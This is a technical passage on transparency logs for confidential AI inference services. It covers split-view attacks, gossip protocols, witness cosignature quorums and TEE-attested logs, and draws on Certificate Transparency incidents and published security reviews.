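Comparing checkpoints is less useful when a log serves an old one, because the old checkpoint is consistent with newer ones and may just reflect a slow server. In January 2024, participants in the mailing-list thread *get-sth inconsistent in nimbus2024 ?* (2024) noticed a certificate log serving old checkpoints. All the signatures were valid, and the log did not give different hashes for the same size. The remedy is a time limit. WhatsApp's clients, for example, refuse a revocation list after 24 hours. A time limit does not prevent a split view, since the operator can sign fresh checkpoints for both versions every day.

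### WhatsApp's unlinked epochs

Trail of Bits' finding 27 describes how a split view could arise in the log for WhatsApp's Private Processing, because no hash links Cloudflare's signed epochs. Hess and colleagues imagine that Cloudflare gives reader A one digest for epoch *X* and later gives reader B a different one, while all their other epochs match. To find the difference, A and B have to compare every epoch, and they may miss it if either has a gap in their records.

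The revocation list alone gets a new signature every three hours, or 2,920 a year. An auditor's computer could easily compare that many digests, but Hess and colleagues point out that an ordinary user's phone would first need to have stored every epoch it had ever received.

For a short-term fix, they suggest a hash chain:

*D*(*X* + 1) = SHA256(*D*(*X*), *T*(*X* + 1)),

where *T*(*X* + 1) is the new artifact and *D*(*X*) is the log's digest at epoch *X*. If A and B then had the same digest for the latest epoch, they would know that their entire histories matched. In the long term, the reviewers recommend a Merkle tree, which would also give short proofs to readers who had missed some epochs.

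Hess and colleagues list the finding as unresolved, but rated it informational because collusion between Meta and Cloudflare was outside their review's scope. Meta replied that an attack would require two separate parties to cooperate, and that future versions would let people verify artifacts cryptographically without trusting any third party. In its October 2026 paper, Meta still describes "a simple log maintained by a third party" that does not use a Merkle tree. A hash chain would also fit that description, but Meta mentions only unique artifacts, timestamps, numbered epochs and signatures in its account of the log. A chain adds one hash per epoch, so it is hard to see a technical reason for the delay.

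The same two companies already link epochs elsewhere. WhatsApp keeps a directory of its users' encryption keys, and *key transparency* is the practice of logging such a directory so that nobody can secretly substitute a key. Each epoch of the directory has the form

counter / previous root / current root,

so a reader can check that one epoch follows from the last. Cloudflare keeps a separate record for each epoch to ensure that it signs only one version, and deletes the record after a month. It then checks, as a slower second step, that the new tree only adds to the old one. The directory covers the keys of billions of people, whereas the log of AI software has only a few thousand entries a year, so size is not the obstacle.

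### Gossip in Certificate Transparency

Linked histories make comparison easy, but someone still has to do it. *Gossip* means that readers exchange checkpoints to find out whether they saw the same log. For Certificate Transparency, an early version of *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, 2014) proposed that browsers and monitors pass checkpoints to web servers. The 2018 version by Nordberg and colleagues combines three methods.

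With *SCT Feedback*, a browser saves each website's certificate and the log's signed promise to include it, then sends both to the same site on a later visit. Suppose an attacker impersonates Alice's bank with a certificate that appears only in a forked log. Once the attack ends and Alice reaches the real bank, her browser sends the bank the saved certificate and promise, which it can pass to an auditor. The bank learns nothing new about Alice, since it already knows that she visits.

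With *STH Pollination*, browsers leave checkpoints at the websites they visit and pick up checkpoints that other browsers left there. Auditors collect them from the same sites and ask the log to prove that they are consistent with its latest checkpoint. This can work even if only a minority of websites take part.

In the more direct *Trusted Auditor Relationship*, the browser sends everything to an auditor the user has chosen. That auditor learns the user's browsing history, so Nordberg and colleagues expect this method to be rare. It suits web crawlers, which have no privacy to protect, and companies that already monitor their own networks.

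Not all of these methods transfer to an AI service. SCT Feedback works because the real bank is also a victim and wants to expose the impostor. An AI service would itself be the suspect, so Alice's phone couldn't just return its evidence there. It would need to leave checkpoints with servers that the operator doesn't control, or send them to an outside auditor.

Gossip can also compromise privacy. A malicious log could give Alice's browser a checkpoint that nobody else received, then recognize her wherever that checkpoint turned up. To limit this, browsers following the draft ignore checkpoints more than 14 days old and logs that issue more than one checkpoint an hour. That leaves at most 14 × 24 = 336 usable checkpoints per log, so many people should share each one. Two colluding logs could still mark browsers with up to 336² = 112,896 different pairs of checkpoints.

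Even returning evidence to the site it came from can let the site link a user's locations. *AD Review*, a review of an earlier draft, gives the example of a browser that collects the evidence in one place and sends it from another without the user visiting the site again. The 2018 version, which expired in July of that year, permits feedback only during an ordinary visit.

### What browsers and messaging apps use instead

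Chrome relies on a central check. According to Stark and Thompson (2020), in *Opt-in SCT Auditing*, Chrome in September 2020 still verified only the log's signature on a promise, not whether the log had kept it. Chrome started to deploy checks for this in March 2021. Google had previously required every certificate to be in at least one log that Google ran, according to Ristić (2022), in *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy*. It dropped that rule in April 2022.

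How much Chrome shares with Google when it checks certificate transparency depends on the user's Safe Browsing setting, according to a member of Chrome's team in the mailing-list thread *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?* (Wang, 2022). With enhanced protection, Chrome selects a small share of connections and sends Google the certificate, the log's promises and the name of the site. With the default setting, Chrome first sends only part of a hash, which doesn't identify the certificate, and gets back the rest of every known hash that begins the same way. It uploads the certificate only if the hash it is looking for should be in that list but is missing. If the user has turned Safe Browsing off, Chrome makes no check.

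DeBlasio (2021) announced the lookup in *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing*. The design shortened each hash to 12 bytes, which made an accidental match very unlikely. Ritter objected that an attacker could deliberately keep generating promises until one matched a hash that Google already knew. DeBlasio agreed that the hashes would probably have to be longer.

This system can catch a split view because a certificate that exists only in Alice's version of a log will be missing from Google's copy. But it isn't gossip, since users never compare their versions of the log with each other and have to trust Google's answer.

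Apple's Messages app uses gossip. It checks contacts' encryption keys against a key transparency log, and according to Apple's *Advancing iMessage security* (2023), it puts hashes from the log in the encrypted part of a small percentage of messages. The recipient's device then checks that the hashes are consistent with the log it has seen. Apple carries the messages but can't read that part of them, so a compromised server can't selectively remove the hashes that would expose it. Apple acknowledges that some inconsistencies can be detected only by outside auditors, but it launched the system with an internal auditing service because the log received more than two billion entries a week, about as many as the largest certificate logs had received in four years.

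WhatsApp could do something similar for Private Processing, since its users also exchange encrypted messages. If the epochs were linked in a hash chain, two phones could compare their complete histories by including one 32-byte digest in an occasional message. Without those links, a phone would have to send every epoch.

### A certificate log that forked by accident

On November 4, 2020, the certificate log Trust Asia 2021 signed a checkpoint for 228,935 entries and, about two hours later, another for 455,962. Ayer (2020) reported in *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs* that the log could not provide a valid consistency proof between them. Ayer's monitor had downloaded the log's entries, and the first 228,935 gave a different root from the one in the first checkpoint.

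Another reader, Kurt Roeckx, had collected checkpoints from the log. They showed that the log had passed 228,935 entries two weeks earlier, and that it had signed the odd checkpoint less than a second before a normal one for 454,600 entries.

The operator traced the problem to a load test. Its engineers had cloned the log in October, and the clone had since received different entries. A configuration mistake then connected one of the test machines to the production system, which signed a root from the clone. Ayer told the operator that the log could not be repaired and would have to start again with a new key. Chrome's team confirmed the inconsistency and decided to retire the affected logs.

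In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer later counted 23 failures of certificate logs from 2016 to 2025, four of which involved inconsistent checkpoints. The causes were a test log that reused a production key, a botched recovery, and the Trust Asia mistake, which affected two logs. None of the four was a deliberate attack. But according to *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, Chrome's team treats nearly all incidents as if they were intentional because it can't tell an accident from an attack.

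A log can fail a check without having forked. In 2021, Ayer's monitor found that the entries in the Yeti 2022 log did not match its signed root. Ayer's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) describes trying every one-bit change to the hash of the faulty entry until one fit the tree. A single bit had flipped, probably because of a hardware error or a cosmic ray. The operator could not repair the log, because that would have required finding an entry that produced the altered hash.

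Monitors caught the Trust Asia fork because the log had served them the stray checkpoint. An operator attacking Alice would send a forked checkpoint only to her phone, so others could discover the fork only if her phone passed that checkpoint on.

### The chance of detection

Suppose the operator deceives *k* clients, and each has an independent probability *q* of comparing its checkpoint with someone who has the public log. One deceived client fails to compare with probability 1 − *q*. All *k* fail with probability (1 − *q*)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one discovers the fork is

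1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

| Share of clients that compare (*q*) | 1 victim | 10 victims | 100 victims | 1,000 victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Gossip among a small share of clients protects well against mass surveillance but poorly against an attack on one person. If 0.1% of clients compare views, an operator who deceives 1,000 people has a 63% chance of being exposed, while one who deceives a single person has a 0.1% chance. Half of all clients would have to compare views for an attack on one person to have a 50% chance of being exposed.

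Alice is more likely to discover a split view if her phone decides at random in each session whether to compare checkpoints. The operator can't return her to the public log, so every later session is another chance to discover the split. If the phone compares in 0.1% of sessions, the chance of discovery reaches 63% after 1,000 sessions, or 100 days at ten sessions a day. This assumes that her phone keeps its saved checkpoint and that the operator can't predict or block the comparisons. The second assumption is a serious one if the operator writes the app.

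The same formula applies to Chrome's checks, which cover only a small share of connections. If that share were one in 10,000, an attack on a single connection would almost certainly go unchecked, but an attack on 10,000 connections would have about a 63% chance of triggering at least one check. Chrome has enough users for these checks to be useful against a log that misbehaves widely.

### How anonymous routing helps, and when it doesn't

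To deceive only Alice, the operator has to know which client is hers. Anonymous routing, which Apple and WhatsApp use, is meant to hide this. If the log evidence arrives over the same anonymous connection as the node's attestation, the operator can't choose a version of the log just for Alice.

The operator could instead show the fork to clients at random. In a service with a million users, showing it to 1% of them would deceive 10,000 people, with only a 1% chance that Alice was among them. If 0.1% of clients compare checkpoints, the chance of discovery would be over 99.99%. The operator would also have to recognize those 10,000 clients when they returned, because each would expect a log that extended the one it had saved.

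Anonymity fails if any part of the exchange reveals who is asking. If Alice's phone fetches checkpoints directly from the operator's server, the server sees her IP address and can send her the forked log. A saved checkpoint can also identify her. If the operator gave her a checkpoint for 103 entries and gave every other client one for 101 or 105, a request for a consistency proof starting at 103 could come only from her.

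The operator can also create a split view of the list of encryption keys for anonymous routing. If it gives Alice a key that nobody else has, any request that uses the key must be hers. Hess and colleagues found that Meta could have identified WhatsApp users this way by changing the keys for its anonymous credentials or its relay protocol. WhatsApp's clients now get both sets of keys from Fastly, an outside company, and check them against a signing key built into the app.

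Some weaknesses remained after the fix review. Hess and colleagues say that an operator could still target users by region, an unresolved issue they rate informational. If Alice is one of a handful of users in a region, an operator could show the fork to everyone there and deceive very few other people. Meta said it planned to weaken the link between when a phone fetches its anonymous credentials and when it first uses them. It expected timing attacks that exploit this link to become harder as more people used the service.

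Anonymous routing also doesn't help if the operator deceives all the users and shows a clean log only to the auditors. Auditors are easy to recognize because they download every entry, often from a known address. They can make this harder by also collecting checkpoints through ordinary phones. Gossip can expose this attack only if some clients compare their checkpoints with an auditor's, but very few need to because there are so many victims. With a million deceived clients, the chance of discovery is over 99.99% even if each client has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of making the comparison.

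## Witnesses and attested log servers

Gossip usually exposes a split view only after a client has sent its data, and it will probably miss an attack on one person. Two other methods are meant to stop the client from accepting a forked log. Independent parties called *witnesses* can countersign the log's checkpoints, or the log server can run in a TEE so that its operator can't make it sign two histories.

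### What a witness checks

The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a specification from the cryptography project C2SP, describes how a witness checks that each new checkpoint extends the last one it signed, for example when a release log grows from 100 entries to 101.

1. The log sends the witness the old size (100), the new checkpoint, and a consistency proof between the two.
2. The witness checks the log's signature on the new checkpoint.
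3. It checks that 100 is the size it has on record. If not, it refuses and replies with the size it does have.
4. It verifies the consistency proof.
5. It saves the new checkpoint.
6. It returns a *cosignature*, which is its own signature on the checkpoint with the current time.

If the operator has prepared two versions of entry 101, an honest witness signs the checkpoint for whichever version arrives first. The second checkpoint has the same tree size but a different root hash, so the witness rejects it. The witness may keep the rejected checkpoint, which bears the log's signature, as evidence of misconduct.

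The witness has to treat steps 3 to 5 as a single operation. Suppose it has 100 entries on record when requests for 101 and 102 arrive together, and both pass the checks. If it saves 102 and then overwrites that with 101, it loses its record of entry 102 and would later sign a log with a different entry 102.

The log attaches the cosignatures to its checkpoint, and a node can send them to Alice's phone with its attestation and inclusion proof. Her phone checks the cosignatures without contacting the witnesses, so they learn nothing about her. C2SP recommends the ML-DSA-44 signature scheme, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Each signature is 2,420 bytes, so five add about 12 KB, compared with 320 bytes for five signatures in the older Ed25519 scheme.

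According to transparency.dev, one witness is enough to show that a log is append-only, but showing that everyone has the same log takes several. A participant on the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency log project that relies on witnesses, similarly explained that a cosignature doesn't rule out a split view, because it covers only what the log has shown that witness. A witness that is new or has lost its records has no earlier checkpoint to compare, so it signs the first one it receives without a proof.

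Witnesses normally ignore what the entries contain. However, the related specification *Transparency Log Cosignatures* allows a cosigner to make additional statements about a checkpoint, so an auditor could use a cosignature to vouch for more than consistency.

### How many cosignatures a client needs

Suppose Alice's app lists *n* witnesses and accepts a checkpoint only if at least *k* have signed it. Of these *n*, *f* are dishonest and will sign anything. The operator wants to show Alice one branch of the log and the auditor another.

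Each honest witness signs at most one branch, because no consistency proof leads from one branch to the other. The honest witnesses therefore supply at most *n* − *f* signatures between the two branches. Each dishonest witness can sign both, which adds up to 2*f*. The total for both branches is at most

(*n* − *f*) + 2*f* = *n* + *f*.

The operator needs *k* signatures on each branch, or 2*k* altogether. The attack is impossible if

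2*k* > *n* + *f*.

A post to the Sigsum mailing list (2023) derives an equivalent condition by assuming the attacker splits the honest witnesses as evenly as possible between the branches.

With *n* = 7 and *k* = 5, the condition holds for up to two dishonest witnesses. The operator could show one branch to three of the five honest witnesses and the other to the remaining two. If both dishonest witnesses signed both branches, the first would have five signatures and the second four, so only the first would be acceptable. With a third dishonest witness, the operator could split the four honest ones evenly and get five signatures on each branch.

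The log also has to keep working when some witnesses are offline. It can collect *k* signatures as long as no more than *n* − *k* witnesses are offline.

| Signatures required from seven witnesses | Dishonest witnesses it can withstand | Offline witnesses it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 6 | 0 |

Dishonest witnesses can also refuse to sign. If the two in the example did, the log would need all five honest witnesses online. To withstand *f* witnesses that may sign everything or nothing, the client must set *k* no higher than *n* − *f*. Substituting *k* = *n* − *f* into the safety condition gives *n* > 3*f*, so withstanding three such witnesses requires at least ten in total.

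Requiring signatures from a simple majority of witnesses is not enough to stop a log from presenting two conflicting branches. In January 2025, participants on the Sigsum mailing list discussed requiring signatures from eight of 15 witness devices. One pointed out that an attacker who controlled the log and one device could defeat this rule. The attacker would show each branch to a different set of seven honest devices, and the compromised device would sign both, giving each branch eight signatures. Requiring ten signatures would withstand four dishonest devices and still allow five to be offline.

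### What the auditor must require

The calculation assumes that Alice's phone and the auditor apply the same rule, but they don't have to. A reply on the Sigsum mailing list noted that the proposed policy was for users and did not settle how monitors should behave. If the phone requires *k*c signatures and the auditor requires *k*a from the same *n* witnesses, the condition becomes

*k*c + *k*a > *n* + *f*.

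A strict auditor can therefore make up for a weak client rule. If the phone accepts eight of 15 signatures and the auditor requires 12, the operator needs 20 signatures to show them different logs, which it cannot get if four or fewer witnesses are dishonest.

No rule helps if the phone and the auditor use entirely different witnesses, because the operator can show each group of witnesses a different branch, and every witness can honestly sign the one it sees.

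The auditor also has to check the times on the cosignatures, or the operator could keep showing it an old checkpoint. An honest witness that has signed the larger log won't sign the smaller one again, so under the same condition the operator can't get enough recent cosignatures for the old checkpoint. According to the witness protocol, monitors may need more cosignatures than clients, but its section on how monitors should get them is unfinished.

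### Witnessing in 2026

The Witness Network maintains lists of logs whose operators want cosignatures, and witnesses can download these lists automatically. Most witnesses with published terms are still for testing. Google's TrustFabric team runs development and staging witnesses on a best-effort basis and is still preparing a production one. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a witness that updates its lists every 15 minutes and is fairly likely to encounter bugs. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* describes a testing witness that accepts up to ten requests a second, with support promised until December 2029. An AI service that releases weekly would need very little of that capacity but would want a firmer commitment to availability.

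Sigsum verifiers already require cosignatures. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes the project's first built-in policy for production use, which lists two logs and three witnesses. The encryption tool age uses this policy for its releases. Three companies operate the witnesses, but Rudberg acknowledges that all three have the same parent. A government order to the parent might therefore affect every witness at once, in which case *f* would be 3. One of Sigsum's test policies requires two of three signatures. It keeps working if one witness goes offline, but can't withstand even one dishonest witness.

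Removing a witness from a policy can also make older proofs fail verification. In *Handle historical Sigsum policies*, the developer mchack-work considers a product whose stored proof has a cosignature from a witness that later shuts down. The product's developers remove the witness from their policy, and a customer who then buys the product cannot verify it. Sigsum's named policies never change once released, so an old proof continues to pass under its original policy. An AI operator could avoid the problem by collecting new cosignatures on a current checkpoint and sending them with a new inclusion proof.

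Rekor's second version was released without witnessing in October 2025, and Sigstore enabled it in the next release, on November 10. But Sigstore has kept version 1 as the default, so projects have to choose version 2 to get built-in witnessing. Neither Sigstore's announcement of version 2 nor NVIDIA's guide to using it mentions a requirement for clients to check cosignatures. If a client accepts checkpoints without cosignatures, an operator can leave them out of a forked log's checkpoints and the client will still accept it.

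AI services have not adopted witness quorums either, as far as their published designs show. Apple names no witnesses for its Private Cloud Compute log. Phones running WhatsApp do require Cloudflare's signature, but this amounts to a quorum of one, which does not protect against a dishonest Cloudflare.

Delay was once a serious obstacle to witnessing. In an early Sigsum design, witnesses fetched checkpoints from each log at least once a minute, and a cosigned checkpoint could take as long as five to ten minutes. In a February 2024 discussion of witnessing for Rekor on the Sigsum mailing list, one developer worried that even ten seconds would be longer than existing clients would wait. The current protocol is faster because the log sends each witness the checkpoint and the proof together. Even a ten-minute delay would rarely matter for an AI service, because the operator can collect the cosignatures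 before starting the new nodes.

### Stolen witness keys

A thief who copies a witness's private key can sign a forked checkpoint on any computer. The witness still behaves correctly, but it now counts toward *f*. With seven witnesses and five required signatures, the operator would need three stolen keys.

Such a theft is hard to notice. transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* notes that anyone can compare a log's signed promise with the log's contents, but a witness keeps no history of the checkpoints it has signed. A false cosignature shown only to Alice would go undetected unless her phone passed it on.

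A common precaution is to keep the signing key in a hardware security module, a device that signs with the key without releasing it. Sigsum publishes tools for managing log and witness keys this way. An intruder who controls the witness's server can't copy the key from the module, but can still use the module to sign a bad checkpoint.

The Armored Witness project runs the whole witness on a small custom device. Individuals in different places look after the devices, which makes it harder to physically steal several keys. But according to a post on the Sigsum mailing list, people at Google choose these individuals and control the software updates. A malicious update could compromise every device at once, so 15 devices might offer little more protection than one.

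Another design runs the witness in a TEE on Google Cloud. Google's key service holds the private key and lets only one approved software image use it. An outsider can check the witness in four steps.

1. Read the published audit records to find which image may use the key.
2. Confirm that GitHub built that image from a particular version of the source code.
3. Read the source to make sure it signs only after a valid consistency proof.
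4. Check the audit records again to make sure that nobody else can use the key.

The witness's operator can no longer copy the key or quietly change the software. Users rely on AMD, Google and GitHub instead of the operator, so several witnesses built this way would share the same weak points. transparency.dev calls the project a prototype that is not yet ready for production.

### Running the log in a TEE

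The same protection can apply to the log's own key. *Preventing transparency log key misuse with confidential computing* (Sachde, 2024) proposes letting only attested log software sign with the key, so that an operator who wanted to misuse it would need help from the cloud provider and the chip maker.

The two remaining gaps Sachde identifies are a hidden back door in the log software and a database rollback. In a rollback, the operator stops serving readers, submits an entry, gets the signed promise, and then restores the database from an earlier copy. The entry disappears even though the software has followed its rules throughout. The TEE therefore has to protect the log's history as well as its code.

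In Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), several trusted execution environments agree on each entry and keep copies of the ledger. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues at Microsoft used CCF to build a prototype called the Code Transparency Service, which takes each release through four steps.

1. The AI operator signs a *claim*, a statement that approves the hash of the new image.
2. The service checks the claim against a registration policy, adds it to the ledger, and returns a signed *receipt*.
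3. A node starts the image and presents the claim and receipt with its attestation.
4. Alice's client checks that all three refer to the same image before it sends her prompt.

The policy in step 2 lets this log reject some releases before any client sees them, which a witness doesn't do. At a minimum, the service checks who signed the claim. A stricter policy could require the source code to come from the project's main branch, with a version number that fits earlier releases and two-factor authentication on the repository. Another could require a trusted service to build the image from inputs already in the ledger.

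When a check is too complex for the log to perform, a policy can approve a program that runs in a separate TEE, compiles the image, and signs the claim. After a security patch, the cloud provider can start this process without waiting for a person to sign the result. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues tried the approach on several existing projects, including OpenSSL and the Triton inference server. The builds needed virtual machines with 32 processor cores and 64 GB of memory, but they had to change only a few lines of each project's build file.

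Receipts can also help with outdated software. The service can state in a receipt that no newer release had replaced the one in the claim when the receipt was produced. In the earlier example, release 21 repaired a flaw in releases 12 to 20. If clients required such a receipt to be less than a day old, they would refuse all the flawed releases within a day of release 21's registration.

### What a receipt contains

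The Internet Engineering Task Force is standardizing claims and receipts through a working group called SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *CCF Profile for COSE Receipts*, define the format for logs that use CCF. Each leaf has three parts:

leaf hash = H(*t* ‖ H(*c*) ‖ *d*),

where *t* is a hash of internal details of the transaction, *c* is evidence that the log's nodes have agreed on the entry, and *d* is the hash of the signed claim. A leaf's input is always 96 bytes long and an interior hash's input is 64, so the two can't be confused even though the format has no prefixes.

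The receipt omits the signed root so that the client has to compute it. Otherwise, a careless program could check the signature on a root it received and skip the calculation.

To save time, a CCF node may write an entry to disk before the other nodes have agreed to it. At first it stores H(*c*) instead of the value *c*, and it reveals *c* once they agree. A verifier needs *c* to compute the leaf hash, so nobody can make a valid receipt for an entry that the nodes later abandon.

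The draft defines inclusion proofs but not short consistency proofs. A client with two receipts can therefore check that each entry was in a signed tree, but can't tell whether both trees belong to the same history unless someone audits the ledger.

### Duplicate ledgers and missing entries

Shiina and colleagues warned that an operator can start two copies of genuine log software with different contents. CCF addresses this by giving each new network its own identity. A client that trusts the first network's identity will not accept a receipt from the second unless it also has a reason to trust the second network's identity.

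Disaster recovery can be such a reason. If most of a network's nodes fail permanently, the operator can start a successor that takes over the old ledger. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a malicious operator could start the successor from an earlier point in the ledger and leave out later entries.

Suppose the operator registers a malicious image as entry 101, uses it to read Alice's conversations, and then claims that the network has failed. The successor network starts with only the first 100 entries, so an auditor who reads only the new ledger finds nothing wrong. To expose the operator, Alice's phone or an auditor must have kept the receipt for entry 101 and check whether the new ledger contains that entry. A witness that had signed the 101-entry ledger would refuse to cosign the shorter one as a continuation of it.

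A break in the hardware is more serious because an attacker who compromises the TEE platform could make the network produce invalid entries or separate branches. Running several nodes doesn't prevent this if they all use the same platform. The draft advises clients to audit the ledger and regularly fetch the nodes' attestations, but that would be a lot of work for a phone.

### The IOActive assessment

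Microsoft has since developed the idea into a service called Signing Transparency, which Azure's deployment system is meant to use to verify the software it runs. The ledger application runs on three nodes, which are intended to use AMD's SEV-SNP, while the earlier prototype used Intel's SGX. Microsoft hired the security firm IOActive to review the service between April 28 and June 13, 2025.

IOActive's *Signing Transparency Service Security Assessment* (2025) covers the source code of the service and CCF, along with tests on an instance set up for the review. The testers also sent it 100,000 deliberately corrupted messages. IOActive judged the system's security robust and reported four findings, three of them informational.

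The fourth, rated medium, was a copying mistake in the code that handles AMD attestation reports. The code filled two fields with a value meant for another field, which the program had already moved elsewhere. A script that checked either field would therefore have used unpredictable data. IOActive confirmed that Microsoft had fixed the mistake.

The informational findings had no direct security effect. For example, anyone could ask the test instance for its internal network addresses, but IOActive found no way to use them to break in.

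IOActive's review did not cover the underlying hardware or the *bootstrap*, the process that first sets up the service with its initial code, secrets and users. It also did not evaluate claims that depend on how Microsoft runs the service in production. IOActive praised a formal mathematical model of how the nodes reach agreement, but did not verify it. The results are good evidence about the code as it stood in April 2025, but they don't show that Microsoft's live service runs that code or that the service was set up honestly.

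### Who checks the log's software

An attested log brings back the original problem of finding a trustworthy reference value. Alice's client accepts a node because the node's measurement is in the log, and relies on the log because a TEE protects its software. But checking the log's software also requires a reference value for its measurement. Looking up that value in the same log would prove little, since malicious log software could add an entry for itself.

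If the client carried the value, every update to the log would require an update to the client. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues instead have each version of the log approve the next. The operator registers a claim for the new version, the running version checks it against a policy in the ledger, and the new nodes gradually replace the old ones. If a version follows the rules, the next version must be in the ledger before it runs.

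This reasoning fails at the first version that breaks the rules. An auditor can look for that version by replaying the ledger and examining each approved update. But no earlier version approved *v*0. IOActive notes that the bootstrap creates the log's root of trust, and that a compromised bootstrap could allow later malicious changes that still appear properly recorded. It recommends making the bootstrap repeatable so others can verify the result. Operators could also publish the initial measurement somewhere they do not control, such as a second log with its own witnesses.

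Witnesses avoid the problem because they check only the checkpoints the log produces, regardless of what software it runs. The client still has to start with the right list of witnesses, and the company that writes the app usually chooses that list.

### Choosing between the two

| | Witness quorum | Attested log |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the client must trust | Enough witnesses that 2*k* > *n* + *f* | The TEE's maker, the log's software, and whoever set it up |
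| Delay for a new entry | Seconds with current designs, up to ten minutes in Sigsum's early one | Time for the log's own nodes to agree |
| Servers offline | No new cosigned checkpoints if more than *n* − *k* witnesses are missing | No new entries if a majority of nodes fail |
| Trust misplaced | The operator can get a quorum for both branches | The log can issue valid receipts for a false history |
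| Checks on a release before logging | None | Whatever the registration policy requires |

In both designs, as with Rekor, an outage delays new releases, including urgent security patches, but clients can still verify existing releases. If clients also require recent proofs, such as the one-day receipt, they will reject even current nodes once those proofs expire.

The designs differ more in the evidence they leave if someone defeats them. Any two quorums of five from seven witnesses share at least three members, so two conflicting checkpoints would identify at least three witnesses whose keys had signed both. That evidence would not show whether the witnesses were dishonest or their keys were stolen. Conflicting receipts from an attested log would implicate the log, but might not show whether the chip, the software or the operator was at fault.

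An AI service that uses the same type of TEE for its nodes and its log also exposes both to the same flaws. For example, WhatsApp's nodes use AMD's SEV-SNP, and Microsoft's log is intended to use it too. If a service combined the two, an attacker who exploited a serious enough flaw in SEV-SNP might be able to forge a node's attestation and also obtain a receipt for software that was never in the public ledger. Witnesses on different hardware would not share that flaw.

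Witnesses are better at preventing a split view if their operators are independent and clients require a large enough quorum. They cost little to run, and the protection they provide does not depend on the log's hardware or software. An attested log is more useful for enforcing rules about what enters the log. A service could use both by having witnesses cosign the attested log's checkpoints. The witnesses would then detect lost entries, and the log's registration policy would keep out some of the releases that witnesses would have cosigned without inspecting.
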